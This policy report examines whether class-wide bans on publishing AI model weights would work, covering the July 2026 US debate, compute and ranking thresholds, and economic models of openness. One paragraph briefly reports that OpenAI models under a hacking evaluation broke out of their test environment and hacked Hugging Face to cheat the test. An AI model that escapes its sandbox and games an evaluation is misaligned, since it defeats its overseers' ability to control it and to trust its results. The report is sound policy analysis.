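# Would class-wide bans on publishing AI model weights concentrate power and drive evasion?

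## Published model weights, class-wide bans and the four objections to them

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private, and others publish them online. Officials and commentators have considered banning publication for whole categories of model. The idea drew wide attention in the United States in July 2026, after a Chinese company announced an open model nearly as good as the best American ones.

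A *closed model* stays on its developer's servers. *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that when someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, their prompt goes to the company's computers, which send back a response. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can filter requests, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

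An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some need specialised hardware, others fit on a personal device, and most of the capable ones are Chinese. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

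Users can run a published model without the developer. Their data can stay on their own machines, and the developer has no record of what they ask. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a hospital's records, but it can also remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that the developer cannot recall a release, because the copies belong to whoever downloaded them.

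Many customers of open-weight models don't download them but rent access from hosting providers, which are firms that run models on their own computers. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, points out that these providers may offer contractual protections and established security controls. Hosting providers also matter to the legal question, because a regulator can find and fine a company far more easily than an individual who has a copy of the weights.

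### Four rules that public debate runs together

Here, a class-wide ban is a rule that forbids publishing the weights of any model in a category, such as all models above a certain size or from one country. The rule applies without any assessment of individual releases. In the summer of 2026, people also used "ban" for rules that work quite differently.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves alone |
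|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing | Developers within the country's legal reach | Hosted access to the same models, copies already in circulation, releases abroad |
| Ban on use | Firms and agencies in the country that run or host the models | Publication itself, and every user abroad |
| Export licence | Whoever passes weights or access to a foreign person | Domestic customers whose nationality the seller can check |
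| Test before release | Developers of models above some level of capability | Every model that passes, and every model below the line |

Most of the options US officials discussed were bans on use. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) listed four from the year before. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Axios' source expected this to cut off unlicensed American access. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The other two options were supply-chain rules and an official advisory against the models. None of the four would have stopped a Chinese company from publishing weights, or anyone outside the United States from downloading them.

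Export licences can be milder than bans for closed models, but for open weights a general licence requirement comes close to a ban on publishing. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that publishes weights does not even have an account system to check. Licensing would require it to identify each recipient, which a commentary in Just Security describes as "destroying the core of open access."

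Testing models before release also involves a ban, though only on individual models that fail. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that reviews have no force unless the government bans those models.

### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July the Chinese startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that independent rankings placed near the top, and promised to release its weights on July 27. On July 20 Axios reported signs that the administration could ban advanced Chinese models. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped the earlier efforts, but some of them had since left. Within days, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open models but accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, meaning that it trained its model on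 the outputs of an American one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct. According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Beijing was reportedly considering its own export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

The industry responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that open weights give startups and universities models they could not afford to train, increase competition among developers and cloud firms, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside reviewers find flaws sooner. They also warned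 that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, and asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions."

According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the chipmaker Nvidia organized the letter, and the three leading closed developers were at first missing from it. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 names by the following Tuesday, and the total later passed 230. The later list that Microsoft posted includes Amazon, which was absent on that Tuesday, but not Anthropic.

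Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would miss the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

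Amodei disagreed with the letter on safety. In the full statement on Anthropic's site, he rejected two of its claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He gave biology as a counterexample. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted the matter settled case by case, through testing. The letter's analogy with open-source software is weakest in biology, because a programmer who finds a software bug can usually fix it, whereas finding a new route to a pathogen does not provide a defence against it. However, Amodei presented the danger as a possibility and did not show that open models already offer such a route.

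Both sides had money at stake. The letter's signatories include Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which sell hosted access to published models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. The head of a startup lobby, quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies." On the other side, Amodei acknowledged that a ban on use would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting that protection. OpenAI signed the letter while its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, was calling open weights "inherently decelerationist," arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law &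 Economics, reports Ball's view in order to rebut it. Because of these financial interests, the statements made that month are poor evidence of what a ban would do, though they do show where each party stood.

No ban followed that summer. The administration's voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and whether to restrict American use of Chinese models was still being negotiated separately.

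### The case for a ban, and who makes it

The argument for a broad ban is that publishing weights cannot be undone. If a developer discovers that a hosted model can help build a weapon, it can add a filter the same day or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into a published model, in some cases within minutes, as MacCarthy reports.

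Testing before release would answer this if tests were reliable. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers tightened the safeguards on new models in 2025 partly because they could not rule out that further evaluation would reveal dangerous capabilities. A company that hosts its model can respond to such doubt with extra monitoring, but it cannot monitor how others run weights it has published. Publication also cannot be undone, whereas a legislature can repeal a ban that proves needless. On this reasoning, a crude rule that errs towards caution may work better than a fine-grained one that depends on tests.

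The worry gets some support from an incident in the same month, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills with their safeguards turned off. The models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site offers open-weight models for download, to cheat on the evaluation. Uren expects open-weight models to reach that level of skill before long, and expects someone to remove their safeguards when they do.

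The argument depends on a ban actually keeping the weights out of dangerous hands. It also supports a line drawn at some level of capability much better than it supports a ban on all open weights, because irreversibility does no harm where the release is harmless. Nearly everyone who takes the argument seriously stops at such a line. MacCarthy wants the government to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment, but calls a general ban "a terrible idea." *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* holds that release would do net harm above a higher level of capability, but advises people concerned about existential risks not to campaign against releases below it. Meta's safety framework, as the Safety Report summarises it, rules out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness tied to demonstrated safety.

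Public advocates of banning all open weights are hard to find. The closest example on record comes from an anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

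A broad ban could still take effect without anyone defending it. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, argues that Anthropic's campaign against distillation amounts to asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, since products built on them depend on continued improvement. That reading goes further than Amodei's stated position. But any rule aimed at conduct or exports can remove a whole category of models, and the objections to a class-wide ban then apply to it.

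### The objections as claims that evidence can test

Critics first object that a class-wide ban treats different releases the same way. This objection assumes that models within any workable category differ widely in *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. That assumption is wrong if a model's size, training cost or country of origin closely predicts how dangerous it is.

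They also say that a ban ends low-risk uses. It ends a use only where no alternative will serve, so the relevant comparison is with hosted access. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models, its analysis required sending real attack commands to a model, and the safeguards of the hosted frontier models blocked it. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. This is one case, from a firm with unusual skills and a stake in open models, but it shows that hosted access did not serve a low-risk use that week.

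The third complaint, that a ban shifts power to closed developers and governments, covers three kinds of power, and they need not move together.

- Power over prices is the ability to charge more because customers have nowhere else to go. Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, speak of a "monopoly-level premium" that open models let startups avoid.
- Power over access is the ability to decide who may use a model and for what, whatever the price. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's abilities when customers used it to improve other models.
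- The power of the state over both grows when a few companies hold every capable model. The order of June 12 reached all users of two models through one company, and no comparable order could reach copies on thousands of private machines.

A ban might leave five closed companies competing fiercely on price and still give a government a list of only five firms to instruct.

Evasion, the last objection, can mean that developers and users move to another country or that copies circulate in secret. Lambert thinks a ban that China does not share would fail, because a malicious user could still easily obtain the forbidden model. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a few platforms and cloud companies that the law can reach, and that driving a model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary users. He concedes that offshore facilities are the real difficulty and looks to cooperation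 with China. His reply works better for ordinary users than for determined ones, who are the reason for the ban. Measuring evasion therefore requires knowing who still obtains the banned models, as well as how many people do.

The objections are also in tension with one another. If banned weights circulate freely, closed developers gain less power and fewer uses disappear. Critics can hold all four objections only by applying them to different people, with businesses obeying the law, losing their tools and paying the closed companies while criminals keep using the weights. This is coherent, but it depends on the two groups behaving very differently.

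The strength of each objection depends on the rule. A ban on use falls almost entirely on law-abiding domestic firms, so it is open to the objections about lost uses and power, and it does little against misuse. A ban on publishing restricts domestic developers but leaves foreign substitutes available, so its main weakness is relocation. Export licences for published weights share that weakness and give the state more discretion, because officials decide who receives one. Tests before release largely meet the objection about treating unlike cases alike. They do less about power, because someone has to run them, and Lambert expects a government review to move more slowly for open models than for closed ones. They do least about evasion, since Amodei himself wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part.

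## How laws and proposals define the models to be restricted

The objection that a class-wide ban treats different kinds of releases alike would be much weaker if lawmakers could define a class that contained the dangerous models and few others. The closest attempts in legal texts are a US export rule of January 2025, the European Union's AI Act, and a Chinese draft of October 2026. None of them bans publishing all large or capable models, but together they use several of the criteria that such a ban would need. American politicians have proposed another criterion, country of origin.

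### Training compute

Laws and proposals most often set the threshold by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A standard estimate is six times the number of word fragments in the training text, multiplied by the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) active for each fragment. Developers can calculate this before training starts, without any safety test.

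The US rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company needed a licence or an exemption to send those weights abroad. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Commerce Department reasoned that sending an advanced model to any other country, even an ally, made it more likely that China or another country of concern would get it.

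The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk." The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start imposing fines a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

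The Act exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from the technical documentation it requires of others, provided the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above the threshold, developers that publish their weights have the same systemic-risk duties as those that keep them private. The Act does not forbid publication, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights are already public, such an order could do little more than remove the official download.

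A compute line meant to pick out the most capable models can catch a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU line. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on January 20, 2025, five days after the US rule appeared in the Federal Register. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line and a thirtieth of the US line. Yet by DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while Llama solved about 23%. These scores measure skill at mathematics, which is not the same as danger.

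Both errors grow as the technology improves. As hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed compute threshold. Capable models can stay below it through better training methods or distillation, which copies some of a large model's abilities without repeating its training. To correct for these errors, the EU lets developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission add models below it on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. These corrections make the threshold more accurate, but they require the case-by-case judgement that a simple number was supposed to avoid.

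### Capability rankings

China's draft uses two measures besides compute. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it on October 16, 2026, as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer from a small outlet that read the annex, the draft would restrict any large model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

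The ministries named no models, but *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) compares some well-known ones with these conditions. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong puts it in the global top ten, so the ranking condition covers it even though it is below the size threshold.

However, a ranking compares models with one another, so ten models will always be in the top ten, whether or not any is dangerous. Suppose DeepSeek had kept V4-Pro's weights private until now. The draft would restrict their export while the model ranked tenth and lift the restriction once a newer model pushed it to eleventh, although the weights had not changed. The draft would also restrict V4-Pro for its general ability, without any finding that it could help someone build a weapon.

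General rankings miss specialised models too. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences and can write new ones. It would not appear in a ranking of chatbots, and its training took only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet its developers thought misuse plausible enough to exclude viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed this problem by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

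China's draft also has entries defined by what a technology does. It would ban the export of AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. These entries describe the danger most directly, but they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses them alongside GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete software attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. The draft does not mention GLM-5.3, and most requests to such a model have nothing to do with attacks. An official would have to decide whether the model counts as a malicious-code technology, a coding assistant or both.

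### Country of origin

On July 30, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the US Commerce Department to bar every company that does business with the federal government from using Chinese open models, according to *听说中国开源大模型或遭限制，连美国企业都急了* (2026), an article opposing the idea in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Cotton proposed a ban on use, but a law against hosting or distributing weights could also define the restricted models by country of origin.

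A model's origin is easy to establish when the developer first releases it, but much harder once others build on it. Singapore's national AI programme built its SEA-LION v4 model by adapting Alibaba's Qwen to Southeast Asian languages, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). A rule against Chinese models would restrict this Singaporean public project if it covered derivatives, but if it excluded them, anyone could bring in a Chinese model after a little fine-tuning. Neither version would apply to Evo 2, because its developer, the Arc Institute, is American.

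The developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to what a stranger could do with the weights. It is more relevant to other risks, such as hidden behaviour that a government might have a developer plant, or reliance on updates that a government could cut off. But these risks mainly threaten people who use the model, so they are a stronger reason to limit its use in sensitive places than to ban publishing its weights.

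### Publication itself

The simplest class would be all models with published weights. It would include SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face. The smallest has 135 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold for restriction in China's draft. Claude Mythos Preview did slightly better than GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's attack tests, but the class would exclude it because its weights are private. Anthropic's control over its customers may justify that exclusion, but it is no reason to ban SmolLM2.

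The American and Chinese drafters both treated publication as a reason for leniency. The American rule, ECCN 4E091, did not cover published weights. The Commerce Department explained that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing them without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would keep little from anyone. Under this rule, a developer might need permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but could post them online without permission.

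The exclusion is weak evidence that publishing powerful models is safe, because the department was judging the models of January 2025 and its reasoning allowed for a different conclusion once open models caught up. There is also no record of how the rule worked in practice, since the department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the whole framework. Its main reasons were the burden on American companies and the offence to other countries.

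China's draft goes further than the American rule, because it would require a licence for some new publications. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation of how the controls would apply to a restricted model:

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
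| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No control |
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| New publication of weights | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Private weights on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Private weights on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence |

A company publishing a new model above one of the three thresholds would therefore have to apply for a licence but could expect approval almost immediately. The published material does not specify the grounds for refusal. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that lawyers who took part in the consultation were waiting to see whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

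One entry in the draft offers no automatic licence. Stan (2026) explains in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data," a legal category for data that bears on national security and other vital interests. Since the automatic-licence provision treats publishing weights as a form of export, this entry could work as a small class-wide ban on publishing. Its aim is to protect secrets that a model might reveal. Defining the restricted models by their training data closely fits that aim, though outsiders would struggle to check what a company trained on.

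A lighter duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, which includes licensing it for use abroad. On MOFCOM's form, they must state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. These details are easier to give for a sale than for a release that anyone can download, but Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the same about some of its models, according to Token Runner, which stresses that registration is not a licence.

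Developers have continued to release very large models. By November 21, People's Daily had reported that Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. If Rong's figures are right, the model exceeds the two-trillion threshold. Its release shows that such a model can be published under the interim system, but not how officials would handle licences.

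The comment period closed on November 15. No final catalogue had appeared publicly by early December, so the registration duty was apparently still in force and the licence requirement still a proposal.

The draft is milder than what officials had discussed earlier in the year. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it chose. That seems right. An automatic licence places little burden on a developer, but once developers have to file for licences, officials can stop approving them without first setting up a system of control.

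### Rules, standards and irreversible mistakes

All these lines involve a trade-off between what legal theorists call rules and standards. A *rule* settles in advance what the law forbids, such as driving above 50 kilometres an hour, while a *standard*, such as "drive safely," leaves that to whoever judges the case. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the extra work where the same kind of case comes up often. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, too many for any agency to examine individually, but a numerical line quickly clears almost all of them.

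Rules are also harder to dispute than standards. Under a standard, a developer with good lawyers can dispute every test result, and an official can favour a national champion. Under a rule such as a 10^26 FLOP threshold, a developer either passed the threshold or did not. China's commerce ministry similarly says in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that technical thresholds give companies clear boundaries, but its "top ten" condition invites dispute about which evaluations are mainstream. Developers can also avoid a numerical threshold by stopping just short of it.

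A rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover, because it replaces what lawmakers care about with something easier to measure. Someone also has to keep updating that measure. The Chinese ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from its list, and the lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said the control points for some AI entries kept changing during a few months of drafting.

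Defenders of a broad ban can accept all this and still say that catching too much is the better mistake, because nobody can undo a release. Simple arithmetic shows when they would be right. Suppose a fraction *p* of the models in a class is dangerous, and releasing one of those adds harm *H*. Releasing a harmless model brings a benefit *B*. The alternative to a ban is a test that misses a fraction *m* of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the ban does better when

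*p* × *m* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*

A ban on the whole class is better than a test if the harm from dangerous models that the test would miss exceeds the benefit of harmless models that it would allow. In an invented example, 1% of the class is dangerous, and the test misses a fifth of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks a tenth of the harmless ones. The ban is then better only if one dangerous release does more than about 450 times as much harm as one harmless release does good. If 20% of the class is dangerous and the test's error rates are the same, that threshold falls to 18 times.

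For a model that could help start a pandemic, even 450 times might be easy to reach, so the defenders' reply is a serious one. Irreversibility makes *H* larger, because the harm continues after someone discovers the mistake. But some of the harm from a ban is permanent too, since a startup that has closed does not reopen when the law changes. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, *H* shrinks, because the banned release would have added little.

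The reply also depends heavily on *p*, and so on how closely the restricted class matches the set of dangerous models. A ban on all published weights would cover a huge number of models like SmolLM2, which would bring *p* close to zero. Defining the class by compute or nationality would give a higher *p*, but Llama 3.1 and SEA-LION suggest that it would still cover many harmless models. A narrow class defined by dangerous abilities would raise *p* the most, but identifying the models that belong in it usually requires testing.

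## Formal models of competition, delay and substitutes

The benefit of a harmless release and the harm of a dangerous one depend on how people respond to the rule, although the comparison between a ban and a test treats both as fixed. A developer barred from publishing its weights may change its prices, and an attacker who cannot download one model may find another. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of these responses, which help identify what an argument has to assume. Most of the numbers in these formal models are illustrative, so they cannot show how large an effect would be.

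### Why a developer might hold back without a safety reason

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, study a market with three firms. An incumbent develops an AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model and offers the result to users. Later an entrant offers the deployer a competing model at a low fee. The game has two periods and runs as follows:

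1. The incumbent chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to make its model.
2. The deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting it. Openness makes the work cheaper, and a low fee lets the deployer keep more of the revenue.
3. The entrant arrives, and the deployer picks whichever model will now earn it more.
4. The deployer adapts the model it has picked, and people use the product.

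Openness here covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights, so even a hosted model can be partly open.

For the incumbent, openness has a cost. The tools and technical details it publishes encourage use of its own model, but they also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. On the other hand, the deployer gains experience with the incumbent's model by using it, and in the basic version of the game that experience is worthless with any other model. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

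*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is the deployer's effort in the first period, *k* measures how much experience reduces later costs, and *η* is the incumbent's openness.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. If experience matters little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. If experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. If experience matters a great deal, it charges the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and stays even though the model is fairly open. With the settings in Xu and colleagues' main illustration, full openness works out to 1.5. When *k* passes about 0.19, the incumbent cuts openness to about 0.3, then raises it again as *k* grows. No one in the game misuses a model, so the incumbent restricts openness only to keep the deployer as a customer.

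Forcing the incumbent to open up would not necessarily help. Suppose *k* is 0.265 in the same illustration. The incumbent charges a fee of 0.5 and chooses an openness of 1.48, almost the maximum. If a rule required 1.5, the incumbent could not keep the deployer, so it would give up on the second period and raise its fee to 2.5. The deployer's effort would fall from 5.6 to 3.1 in the first period and rise only from 13.9 to 14.1 in the second, leaving firms and users worse off overall. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In this illustration, the trap appears only in a narrow range, when *k* is above about 0.257, and the model does not apply beyond 0.267. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can reuse its experience with another company's model.

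### Openness thresholds and penalties

The regulator has a larger role in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). To apply exemptions like the one in the EU's AI Act, regulators must decide how open a model has to be to qualify. In the paper, the regulator sets a threshold on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public) and a penalty for models that fall short. A *generalist* has already built a base model, which a *specialist* can fine-tune for a field such as law or medicine. The two bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

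The specialist's best choice is to improve the model's performance by

*ω* × (1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*) / 2

where *ω* is openness, *δ* is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, and *c* is the cost of running the model. If the two split revenue evenly and *c* is 0.01, the specialist adds only 0.0025 at an openness of 0.01, but about 0.19 at an openness of 0.5. Restricted access makes fine-tuning expensive, so less of it happens.

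The effect of the rule depends on how good the base model is. When the model is weak, the right threshold and penalty can make both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. When it is strong, the generalist already earns a lot from selling access, so a rule that forces it to open the model mostly moves money to the specialist, who then improves the model further. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, and neither firm gains. If both are too high, the generalist withdraws the model altogether.

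### What these markets would look like under a ban

Neither game includes a ban on publishing weights, so the effects of a ban can only be inferred. In the first game, a ban would limit openness, *η*, but not reduce it to zero, because documentation and tools would remain available. If openness did fall to zero, the condition for keeping the deployer would hold whenever experience had any value, and the deployer would never leave. That result would support critics who say a ban would lock customers in. The deployer would also still have a choice of two suppliers, because the game assumes an entrant with a cheap and equally capable model. If most of the cheap alternatives are open-weight models, a ban would remove the entrant, and the game does not cover that case.

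In the second game, a ban would cap openness, whereas the rules that Qiu and colleagues study set a minimum. The cap would not affect a generalist with a very strong model, because that generalist would keep the model closed anyway. It would mainly affect weaker models, which their developers would otherwise open to attract specialists. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found a similar pattern in past releases. For each additional ten points by which a new model beat the best open one on a hundred-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. So a ban might change little for the strongest models while preventing the open release of those just below them. If danger rises with capability, the releases it prevented would often be the less dangerous ones.

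In Habibi's model, a firm well ahead of its open rivals can profit from making open development less efficient, because that slows the rivals down. This gives leading closed developers a motive to support a ban, though the model is not evidence that any of them has acted on it.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how much competition open weights create. As the gap between the best model and the best open one shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of measured capability, the estimated share of use going outside the closed models rose from 0.19 to 0.39. Application developers gained the equivalent of 18% or 49% of a year's paid revenue, depending on how the paper measures their sensitivity to price. A ban would presumably undo much of this if it reopened the gap, but it could reopen the gap only by also stopping foreign releases.

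*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which an open-weight model gives business customers a fallback when they negotiate. The fallback changes the fee they pay but not how much anyone invests in safety. By the same logic, banning the open model would raise fees and leave safety investment unchanged. Supporters of a ban might argue that closed developers with secure revenue can spend more on safety, but this result counts against that. The result depends on the assumption that the open model behaves just like the provider's own.

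### Whom withholding delays

None of these market models includes an attacker. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts by observing that keeping a model private delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. He distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release. Defenders, including hospitals, small companies and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, often lack those options. Opportunistic misusers would do harm if it were easy but will not go to much trouble.

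Commey assumes that while a model stays private, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

To compare the groups over time, he adds up the years in which each has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate *ρ*, having it from today onwards is worth 1/*ρ*. Someone who must wait a random time for a substitute gets, on average,

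*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

Commey sets *ρ* at 0.35, so immediate access is worth about 2.86. Under restriction, adversaries get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Restriction therefore lowers the value of access for both groups, but more for defenders. Because *A* always rises with *λ*, restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

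A policymaker may care more about capability on a particular date. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*), so releasing the model raises the group's expected capability by that probability multiplied by the model's usefulness to the group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds about 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders after one year. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95), which narrows the gap, with release adding about 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders.

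Different rates reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries (0.82) as for defenders (0.22). This could describe a field in which the defenders are large institutions with contracts for the best closed models, and the attackers are individuals without money or connections. A difference in usefulness can also reverse the result. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds slightly more for adversaries because the model is five times as useful to them.

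Opportunistic misusers gain the most from release. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost the whole benefit of the model. The common argument that attackers will get the capability anyway may hold for a foreign intelligence service but not for a teenager with a grudge. Safeguards that an expert can remove still have some value, since they may stop people who would not bother to remove them. Commey counts this as a benefit and weighs it against the trouble that safeguards cause for legitimate users.

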